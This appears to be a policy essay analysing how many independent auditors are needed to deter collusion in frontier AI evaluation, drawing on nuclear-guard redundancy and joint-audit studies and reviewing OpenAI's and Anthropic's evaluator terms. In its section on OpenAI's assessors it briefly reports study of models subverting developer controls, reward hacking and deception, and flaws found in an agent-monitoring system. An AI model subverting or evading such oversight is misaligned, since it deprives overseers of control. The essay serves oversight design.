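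Monitoring is probably the hardest measure to apply. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages and actions and auditing a random sample of the logs, but they warn that shared training data can make systems appear to coordinate when they are not. If three AI evaluators all pass the same dangerous model, they may have colluded, or they may have the same blind spot. Repeating the test with the evaluators separated could help distinguish the two. If they report the danger only when separated, contact between them is a likely cause of the earlier result. If they still pass the model, they may share a blind spot or a common policy that requires no communication. In either case, the panel needs a different kind of evaluator.

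## When another auditor makes oversight weaker

The analysis so far has treated an extra auditor as useless at worst, which is right under the one-alarm rule as long as the other auditors carry on as before. Even if the newcomer is certain to take a bribe, the developer must still silence everyone else. But the others may search less carefully once they have a colleague to rely on, or get less of the developer's time because it has another team to host. The newcomer may also leak information. These effects limit how large a useful panel can be.

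### Relying on a colleague to look

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. A thorough search costs an auditor $200,000 and always finds the flaw, while a superficial one costs nothing and never does. If nobody finds the flaw, every auditor on the panel loses an average of $10 million in future business. (All these figures are invented.) A lone auditor that searches superficially expects to lose 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, so it pays the $200,000 for a thorough search.

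On a larger panel, each auditor still pays the full cost of its own search, but an alarm from any one of them is enough. Skipping the search saves an auditor $200,000 and costs it $1 million only if all the others skip too, so it will skip whenever the chance of that is below 20%. If the auditors are alike and don't agree on who will search, each skips just often enough to keep the chance that all the others skip at 20%.

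| Auditors | Chance that each one searches | Average number searching | Chance that the panel finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 96% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 | 91% |
| 6 | 28% | 1.7 | 86% |
| 21 | 8% | 1.6 | 82% |

*All figures rest on invented costs.*

This also undermines the price model, in which the developer had to pay 21 auditors $10 million each. An auditor that never searched has no finding to suppress, so the developer doesn't need to bribe it. If only 1.6 of the 21 search on average, the developer needs about $16 million instead of $210 million. Auditors might search harder if they hoped for a generous bribe, but a bribe that only just covers the expected penalty gives them no reason to.

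Detection can improve as the panel grows, even if each checker becomes less thorough. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) lets each checker choose how thorough to be and finds that each one's miss rate always rises with the number of checkers. The whole team's miss rate falls only if halving a checker's miss rate more than doubles the cost of removing one further percentage point.

Suppose an auditor must spend $200,000 to cut its miss rate to 50%, $600,000 to cut it to 25%, and $1.4 million to cut it to 12.5%. With the same penalty as before, a lone auditor misses the flaw 45% of the time, a panel of six misses it 25% of the time, and no panel, however large, gets below 20%. If all six auditors had searched as hard as the lone auditor, they would have missed the flaw less than 1% of the time.

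### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire for three reasons, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

An extra component can introduce a common-mode error, in which components fail from a common cause. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of a jet. An additional engine can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If we add an invented 10% chance that each engine fails, the plane is lost 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with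 three. An additional guard can similarly weaken security by working for the attackers.

Social shirking is the free riding described above. The psychologist Don Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. That is only a guess, since 100 diligent reviewers could also have shared a blind spot.

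Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup exists. Sagan blames it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Four managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second seal. The cold weakened both seals. Other accounts of the decision emphasise pressure to launch, or a culture that had come to accept known risks. An AI developer might test its model less because six auditors will examine it later. If the extra auditors cut the panel's miss rate by a third but the developer's cutbacks leave 50% more flaws for the panel to find, the same number of flaws will reach the public.

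Sagan shows that more guards could do harm, but not that they usually do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that there is no public data on how strong these effects are, and that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

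| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |

Two guards are best under Sagan's assumption and five under Bunn's milder one. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards soon stop helping but do no noticeable harm. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently think those forces are of some use.

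People can also be braver when there are more of them. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and Bunn argues that a larger force might stand and fight. Similarly, a small non-profit may be more willing to publish a damaging finding if it expects two others to publish the same one.

A later simulation, in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, supports only part of Sagan's case. In the model, infiltration by insiders can make adding guards counterproductive, and shirking makes this worse. Overcompensation does not backfire by itself, though it leaves the system more vulnerable to insiders. Because the simulation was built from Sagan's own hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent with one another more than whether they are true.

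### Two firms auditing the same accounts

Accounting offers some real data from joint audits, in which two firms share the work of checking a company's accounts and sign one opinion. France has required joint audits since 1966 according to Velte (2017), while IFAC's *Joint Audit The Bottom Line* dates the rule for all listed companies with consolidated accounts to 1984. Denmark required them for listed companies from 1930 until 2005, and ending the requirement let researchers compare the two systems.

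*Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied listed Danish companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010. It found that joint audits were associated with higher fees but had no significant association with abnormal accruals. These are profits recorded before the cash arrives, in amounts that the business doesn't explain, and they may mean that managers have manipulated the accounts. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Struggle Over Joint Audit* (2013), found no significant link between joint audits and fees, so the extra cost is less certain than the 2017 result alone suggests.

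Swedish evidence is more favourable. *Joint audit series, Part 3*, by the accounting firm Mazars, cites a 2012 study by Zerni and colleagues, which found that companies that chose joint audits had audits that were better and were also seen as better. Mazars benefits from joint audits, though it concedes that studies reach different conclusions and often look at single effects in isolation. Companies that choose a second auditor may also keep better accounts anyway.

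Free riding may be one reason for the conflict. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) uses a theoretical model to show that pairing a big firm with a small one can lead to free riding and leave the auditors with less precise evidence than a single firm would have gathered. An average over all pairs could hide this effect. AI panels that pair a global consultancy with a 20-person non-profit may be especially prone to free riding.

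The Danish result makes it hard to assume that a second signature improves an audit by itself. But I don't think it shows that a second AI auditor is useless, because abnormal accruals are a rough measure of audit quality and weak evidence about bribery. Joint auditors also divide the work, so they have little chance to contradict each other.

### Scarce staff, leaks and divided time

The tightest constraint in AI is the shortage of qualified people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR, which has about 35 employees, was struggling to hire even though it offered salaries of up to $503,000. Its chief executive said it was short of talent, not money. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR recently received funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared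 with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

Deep audits can occupy several of these people for months. Apollo has committed a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, which is roughly a third of its staff by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If each auditor on a panel assigned four people for 11 weeks to check just one claim, twice a year at each of five developers, a panel of six would need about 55 full-time people and a panel of 21 would need more than 190. Brundage and colleagues put the whole field at a few hundred people.

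A regulator could find more auditors by relaxing its standards. The NTIA, a US government agency that studied AI accountability, warns that demand for evaluators who meet the strictest tests of independence could outstrip supply, but that lower standards may make audits less effective. Under majority rule, adding weaker auditors can make a corruptible majority more likely. If each of three auditors has a 20% chance of being corruptible, the chance that a majority is corruptible is 10%. Adding two auditors who each have a 60% chance raises this to 23%.

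Each additional auditor makes a leak more likely, whatever the decision rule. Auditors may see trade secrets or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards. If each auditor independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 5.9% with six auditors and 19% with 21.

Developers have already asked for precautions that shrink the pool of available auditors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes talks about having company employees watch evaluators at work and about barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. If the second rule applied to whole organisations, and ten qualified auditors split up among five developers, the average panel would have two members.

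In a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and the safety non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The broadcaster CNA reports that both researchers had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but every additional auditor needs another escort.

Some tests can avoid the problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an auditing non-profit, tested Google's Gemini inside a sealed computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Several auditors could work this way with little extra risk, though this method suits fixed sets of questions much better than reading internal documents or interviewing staff.

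Dividing a fixed amount of access among more auditors can also leave none of them with enough. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If three teams had been given two days each, they might all have left without those transcripts.

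Even when auditors work in parallel, the budget and the time of the developer's engineers limit the total amount of auditing. If these allow 60 auditor-days and each team needs five to learn the system, three teams have a combined 45 days left for auditing, six have 30 and twelve have none.

### Remedies and what they cost

Free riding is easier to fix than scarcity. One remedy is to have each auditor file a sealed report on what it tested and found before it talks to the others. An auditor that did nothing then has nothing to copy, and the regulator can see who searched. But auditors duplicate each other's work and can't pool their clues until the regulator has all the reports.

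Named responsibility makes each auditor answer for its own search, even if a colleague finds the flaw. In the first example, each auditor would then expect to lose $1 million by skipping a search that costs $200,000, so all of them would search. The penalty should fall only on auditors that skipped agreed tests, so somebody has to keep and check records of the work.

Naming only a few auditors for each claim saves effort, but like any division of the work, it means the developer has to silence only those few. At $40 million each, silencing two auditors costs $80 million, compared with $240 million for all six. An auditor should count toward the number needed for a claim only if it has examined that claim and signed the result.

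Paying whoever finds a flaw first gives auditors a more direct reason to look. The NTIA mentions bounties as a way to support adversarial testing. If reports are sealed, everyone who found the flaw can count as first and share the bounty. If six auditors share $30 million and the flaw exists one time in ten, each expects $500,000 from a search that costs $200,000. Searching stays worthwhile on panels of up to 14 auditors.

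A shared bounty also deters collusion as effectively as six separate ones. If the other five auditors have taken bribes, the one that reports the flaw collects the whole $30 million, so its price of silence is still $40 million. When all six report a flaw, the regulator pays $30 million instead of $180 million. But a bounty this size still rewards invented problems. Auditors may also keep useful methods from one another or rush to the easiest flaw, though paying more for severe flaws would help with the rush.

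### Where to stop adding auditors

A regulator can compare the harm that one more auditor prevents with the cost it adds. Suppose one model in ten is flawed, and a false clean report on a flawed model costs the public $2 billion. If the developer always tries to collude and any honest auditor would expose the flaw, the average loss per model is $200 million multiplied by the chance that every auditor is corruptible. As before, the table assumes that each auditor has a 20% chance of being corruptible, with a correlation of 0.3.

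| Auditor added | Loss prevented if independent | If temptation varies (beta-binomial) | If one event can compromise all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $32m | $22m | $22m |
| Third | $6.4m | $7.6m | $3.1m |
| Fourth | $1.3m | $3.5m | $0.4m |
| Fifth | $0.3m | $1.9m | Under $0.1m |

*All figures are invented.*

Each auditor might cost about $3.4 million: a $600,000 fee, an expected $1 million from a 1% chance of a $100 million leak, and nearly $2 million from false alarms, even with a second-stage review. At that cost, a third auditor is worth adding if the auditors are independent, and a fourth roughly breaks even if temptation varies. If one event can compromise all the auditors, even the third costs slightly more than it is worth.

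Free riding can easily outweigh these gains. Each percentage point of detection lost costs another $2 million on average. In the first free-riding example, going from three auditors to six lowered detection by more than five percentage points, which would cost about $11 million.

In the price model, evaluating each additional auditor separately gives the wrong answer. If every auditor charges $40 million to collude, the second through fifth add no deterrence because the developer can still afford to pay them all. The sixth deters the developer completely. The regulator should therefore compare the whole panel with having no auditors. Six auditors would cost about $20 million and prevent an average loss of $200 million. A seventh would add only a margin of safety, in case the price is lower than the regulator thinks.

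Regulators can measure how much auditors rely on one another. Bunn recommends using mock attacks on nuclear plants to learn where extra guards stop helping. For AI, a regulator could extend the planted-flaw test by assigning panels of two, four and six at random and recording what each auditor and each panel finds. The auditors shouldn't know which flaws are planted, since people shirk less when they know they are being tested. If panels of six find no more than panels of four, and each member finds less, six is past the useful size for detection. If the price model still requires six auditors, the regulator needs to restore their reasons to search before counting them as six.

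## Judging the arrangements that exist

OpenAI has appointed four outside assessors and Anthropic three. In the running example, deterring collusion took six auditors at $40 million each, so neither company would have enough even if all its assessors examined the same claim. In practice they mostly examine different claims, and some need the company's permission to publish.

### How far OpenAI's four assessors overlap

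OpenAI has given outside testers separate subjects before. It arranged assessments of GPT-5 that covered long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other risks, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. The assessments it announced on 16 November 2026 are more closely related in subject, since all of them concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't.

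thezvi quotes the scopes from OpenAI's announcement. Apollo Research will study subversion, which means a model secretly working against its developer's controls. It will assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring.

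Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Goodfire studies how models work internally and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo and METR could contradict each other about training if they examine the same run. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see results from reinforcement learning runs, but only for agreed models and periods, which may not include the run METR examines. Both may also assess whether OpenAI could detect subversion, if METR's second assessment goes ahead. METR could contradict Transluce indirectly, by finding failures that the tests Transluce approved should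 have caught. Apollo seems to be the only auditor examining subversion during internal use.

Under existing arrangements, we count one auditor on most claims and two on a few. If one auditor in five is corruptible, a single auditor deters the developer in our example only if a reported offer would cost the developer more than $50 million. With two auditors, the threshold is about $8 million if they are independent and about $19 million if the correlation between them is 0.3. A developer that only hints at favours risks much less than any of these amounts.

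Two auditors on one system are also less useful if they publish together. In their summer pilot, METR and Redwood Research both examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pilot shows that evaluators can report problems to OpenAI, but readers of the summary can't tell how much was left out.

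### The terms for OpenAI's assessors

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and a large number of records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

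Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if redactions seriously affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it has access to at least one.

For those models, the formula for the price of silence hardly matters, because the contract already keeps a bad finding from the public without OpenAI having to offer Transluce anything. The full report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there directly, so someone trying to hide a flaw from the board would still have to win over Transluce. But if the committee itself preferred silence, Transluce could not publish the result.

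Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the terms. The follow-up should help detection, since the pilot lasts only six weeks. However, OpenAI could withhold the follow-up while Transluce is still writing its first report.

Apollo's team of six has four months. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or contains intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily check why OpenAI refused a request, so Apollo's right to talk about refusals matters more than OpenAI's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential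 part of the agreement.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. Previous work helps a team know where to look for problems, but it also gives the team a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. thezvi thinks its assignment resembles contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence that its founders cannot be bought. But an auditor whose owners could one day receive billions from the company they audit has a larger conflict of interest than any ordinary audit fee would create. Goodfire can still be useful to OpenAI's engineers, but a regulator counting independent auditors should probably leave it out.

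### The case for these terms and against them

OpenAI argues that assessors should get what they need for a particular claim. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro quotes OpenAI as hoping the assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated." If OpenAI mostly wanted flattering reports, it could have chosen easier assessors than METR and Apollo.

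Critics compare the terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones notes that METR's assessment will cover less than METR proposed in October, and objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor.

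Most of these complaints concern access, but the objections to staff approval and separate terms bear more directly on collusion. It is reasonable for a developer to screen an assessor's staff for security, but the same power lets it reject someone who was difficult last time without giving that as the reason. Separate terms make each assessor bargain alone for access. The oversight board and standard terms described earlier would remove most of the leverage these practices give developers.

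### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its own arrangement a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants outsiders to examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

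CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's.

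METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they write about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. The public will probably hear about anything serious METR finds, unless METR decides not to disclose it.

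That is a strong position, but METR is still only one auditor. Its price of silence may be high, though we can't observe it, but METR has far less to lose than the $800 million a lone auditor would need to have at stake in our example.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. It makes sense to try out an evaluator before trusting it with more secrets, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wants leniency in return. But evaluators want more access and freedom, and a developer that controls both could use them to reward leniency.

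Until SecureBio can publish freely, it adds little to the number of auditors who could alert the public to a biological danger. Anthropic could refuse it permission to publish, and the only consequence for Anthropic would be SecureBio's annoyance. The public has one auditor who can speak about biological risks if METR's broader assessment covers them, and may have none if it doesn't.

The third evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Its work includes testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended, so it might give METR a second opinion on some claims. Anthropic pays for the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent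 evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

Anthropic defends the arrangement on the grounds that the work is urgent and no pooled fund exists. Even so, its share of the investment averages $200 million a year. Accenture may not receive all of that, but if an adverse report put a twentieth of it at risk (an invented share), Accenture could lose $10 million, the price of silence in our example. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

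On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the conditions embedded evaluators must meet to be meaningfully independent. They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and should not accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. There is no sign that it fails the second, but the earlier sections gave reasons to worry about flat fees too if the developer can decide not to renew the contract.

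Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, which has no legal right to stay, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or ask the examiner to leave.

### METR works at both companies

METR is the only organisation on both lists, and it also works with Google and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This could make it more or less independent, depending on which risk one is worried about.

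An evaluator that studies several developers has less to lose if one of them withdraws access. In our example, access worth $12 million was enough to buy a false clean report because the price of silence was $10 million. If METR's access were worth $12 million in total and came equally from four developers, each could threaten only $3 million of it. Studying several developers also shows METR what normal practice looks like, so it can tell when one company's excuse is unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several developers in one exercise, with access to each one's most capable internal models. However, the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so they had some control over the comparison.

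Diversification protects METR only if the developers act separately. If a harsh report on OpenAI made Anthropic and Google nervous too, METR would again have its whole $12 million at stake.

Relying on one evaluator also makes the companies' audits more likely to fail together. If each auditor has a 20% chance of being corruptible, two developers with separate auditors will both have a corruptible one 4% of the time, compared with 20% if they share an auditor. The average number of developers with a corruptible auditor is the same in both cases, and sharing lowers the chance that at least one developer has a corruptible auditor from 36% to 20%. So sharing an auditor is worse mainly if the public needs at least one company to have had an honest audit, or if it treats METR's approval of one company as support for METR's approval of the other.

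Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. If the critics were right, METR's reports would favour Anthropic over OpenAI, and a reader using them to compare the two would be misled even if every statement about OpenAI were accurate. Nobody has produced evidence of such a bias.

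The companies have their own reason to dislike sharing an evaluator, because it could pass one company's secrets to another. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly for this reason. The embedded METR team's work is also hidden from other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people at METR can notice a softened finding, and the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI probably can't compare what they find.

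The obvious remedy is more evaluators as good as METR, but there are few. Anthropic expects developers to use several at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Accenture plans to work for other developers too. If Accenture does, the two companies could soon share two evaluators. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has cautioned that a handful of bodies should not control oversight.

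### Employees who talk to evaluators

A developer that has silenced its auditors still has to worry about its own staff. An employee who knows of a hidden flaw can tell an honest auditor where to look, or reveal later that a dishonest one knew about it.

Suppose ten employees know that an auditor suppressed a finding, and each independently has a 5% chance of saying so. The chance that at least one does is 40%. Added to the 25% chance of exposure by other routes, this raises q to about 55% and the price of silence to $22 million, so ten auditors would be enough under the one-alarm rule instead of 21. If fear of dismissal cut each employee's chance to 1%, the panel would need 16. (All these figures are invented, and employees who hold the same shares and fear the same boss are not really independent.)

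Anthropic and OpenAI handle contact between employees and outside auditors differently. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

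Requiring confirmation protects readers from office gossip, but having to tell OpenAI who got in touch is harder to defend, because the people with the most to reveal would least want their employer to know.

Past dismissals may make employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also believed that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security counted against him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle who is right, and the case predates embedded evaluation, but what current employees believe about it still matters for deterrence. An honest developer would lose very little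 by guaranteeing in writing that nobody will lose their job for talking to an appointed evaluator.

### What the law adds

OpenAI and Anthropic both link their arrangements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Neither company's account of the pledge gives a number of auditors, and OpenAI presents its four mostly separate assignments as support for its commitments. The Accord is voluntary, so it adds no legal penalty to D, the developer's loss from exposure, and the threshold stays at 21 auditors at $10 million each. Breaking a public promise to the White House might still harm a developer, but how much depends on which administration is in office and how much it cares about the pledge.

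Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. A legal duty stops developers from dropping audits when they become inconvenient, but it does little to prevent collusion if a developer can comply by hiring one firm of its choice. A yearly report may also be worth more than a report on one model. If, in our example, customers took it to cover four launches worth $200 million each, V would be $800 million and the panel would have to grow from 21 auditors to 81. On the other hand, next year's auditor can look at last year's records, which helps if a different firm does each audit.

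State fines on their own are unlikely to change the number of auditors needed by much. California's frontier model law, SB 53, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. With a one in four chance of exposure, the maximum fine lowers the developer's average gain by $250,000. In our example, this reduces the panel from 21 auditors to 20, and only because 20 was already the break-even point.

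Two other California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would raise V, because a clean report would protect the developer in court. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures could raise q and L, since people would know where to complain and misconduct could damage an auditor's public record.

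Lawsuits may matter sooner. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, with the attorney general alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." The prospect of large damages gives a developer a reason to fix problems early, but it also makes an auditor's silence more valuable, because a written adverse finding becomes more dangerous to have on file.

The European Union has the largest penalties. Signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. After release, they should give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access. The code doesn't define an adequate number, and the developer chooses the evaluators.

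The EU's AI Act backs up the code by letting the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. One ground for a fine is giving misleading information in response to the Commission's requests. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If the Commission always imposed the maximum when collusion came to light, the developer's average gain from collusion would fall from $200 million to $50 million, and six auditors at $10 million each would be enough, or two at $40 million. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, it would take 19 auditors at $10 million each, or five at $40 million.

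So the EU's penalty could deter collusion more than several extra auditors would, provided developers expect the Commission to use it. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of the arrangements discussed here, this comes closest to an auditor that the developer can neither choose nor dismiss. However, the power is meant for investigating when there is reason to, not for routinely auditing every model a second time.

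### The arrangements side by side

The table leaves out Illinois, where the audits have not begun, and the two California bills.

| Question | OpenAI's four assessors | Anthropic's three evaluators | White House Accord | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many examine the same claim? | Usually one, perhaps two on training and monitoring | Usually one, perhaps two on whether models behave as intended | No number mentioned | An "adequate number" after release |
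| Who chooses them? | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | Anthropic | The developer | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Who pays? | METR and Transluce take no fee | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR uses its own funds | No common fund | No common fund |
| Who controls publication? | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | METR, subject to narrow redactions; Anthropic must approve SecureBio's reports | Private contracts | Mostly private contracts |
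| What do they share? | Reliance on OpenAI for access | Reliance on Anthropic for access | The same small pool of evaluators | The same small pool of evaluators |
| What follows one alarm? | A public report or a report to the board committee, with no announced duty to stop | A public report if METR raises it, with no announced duty to stop | No legal penalty | A possible fine if the developer has broken the Act |
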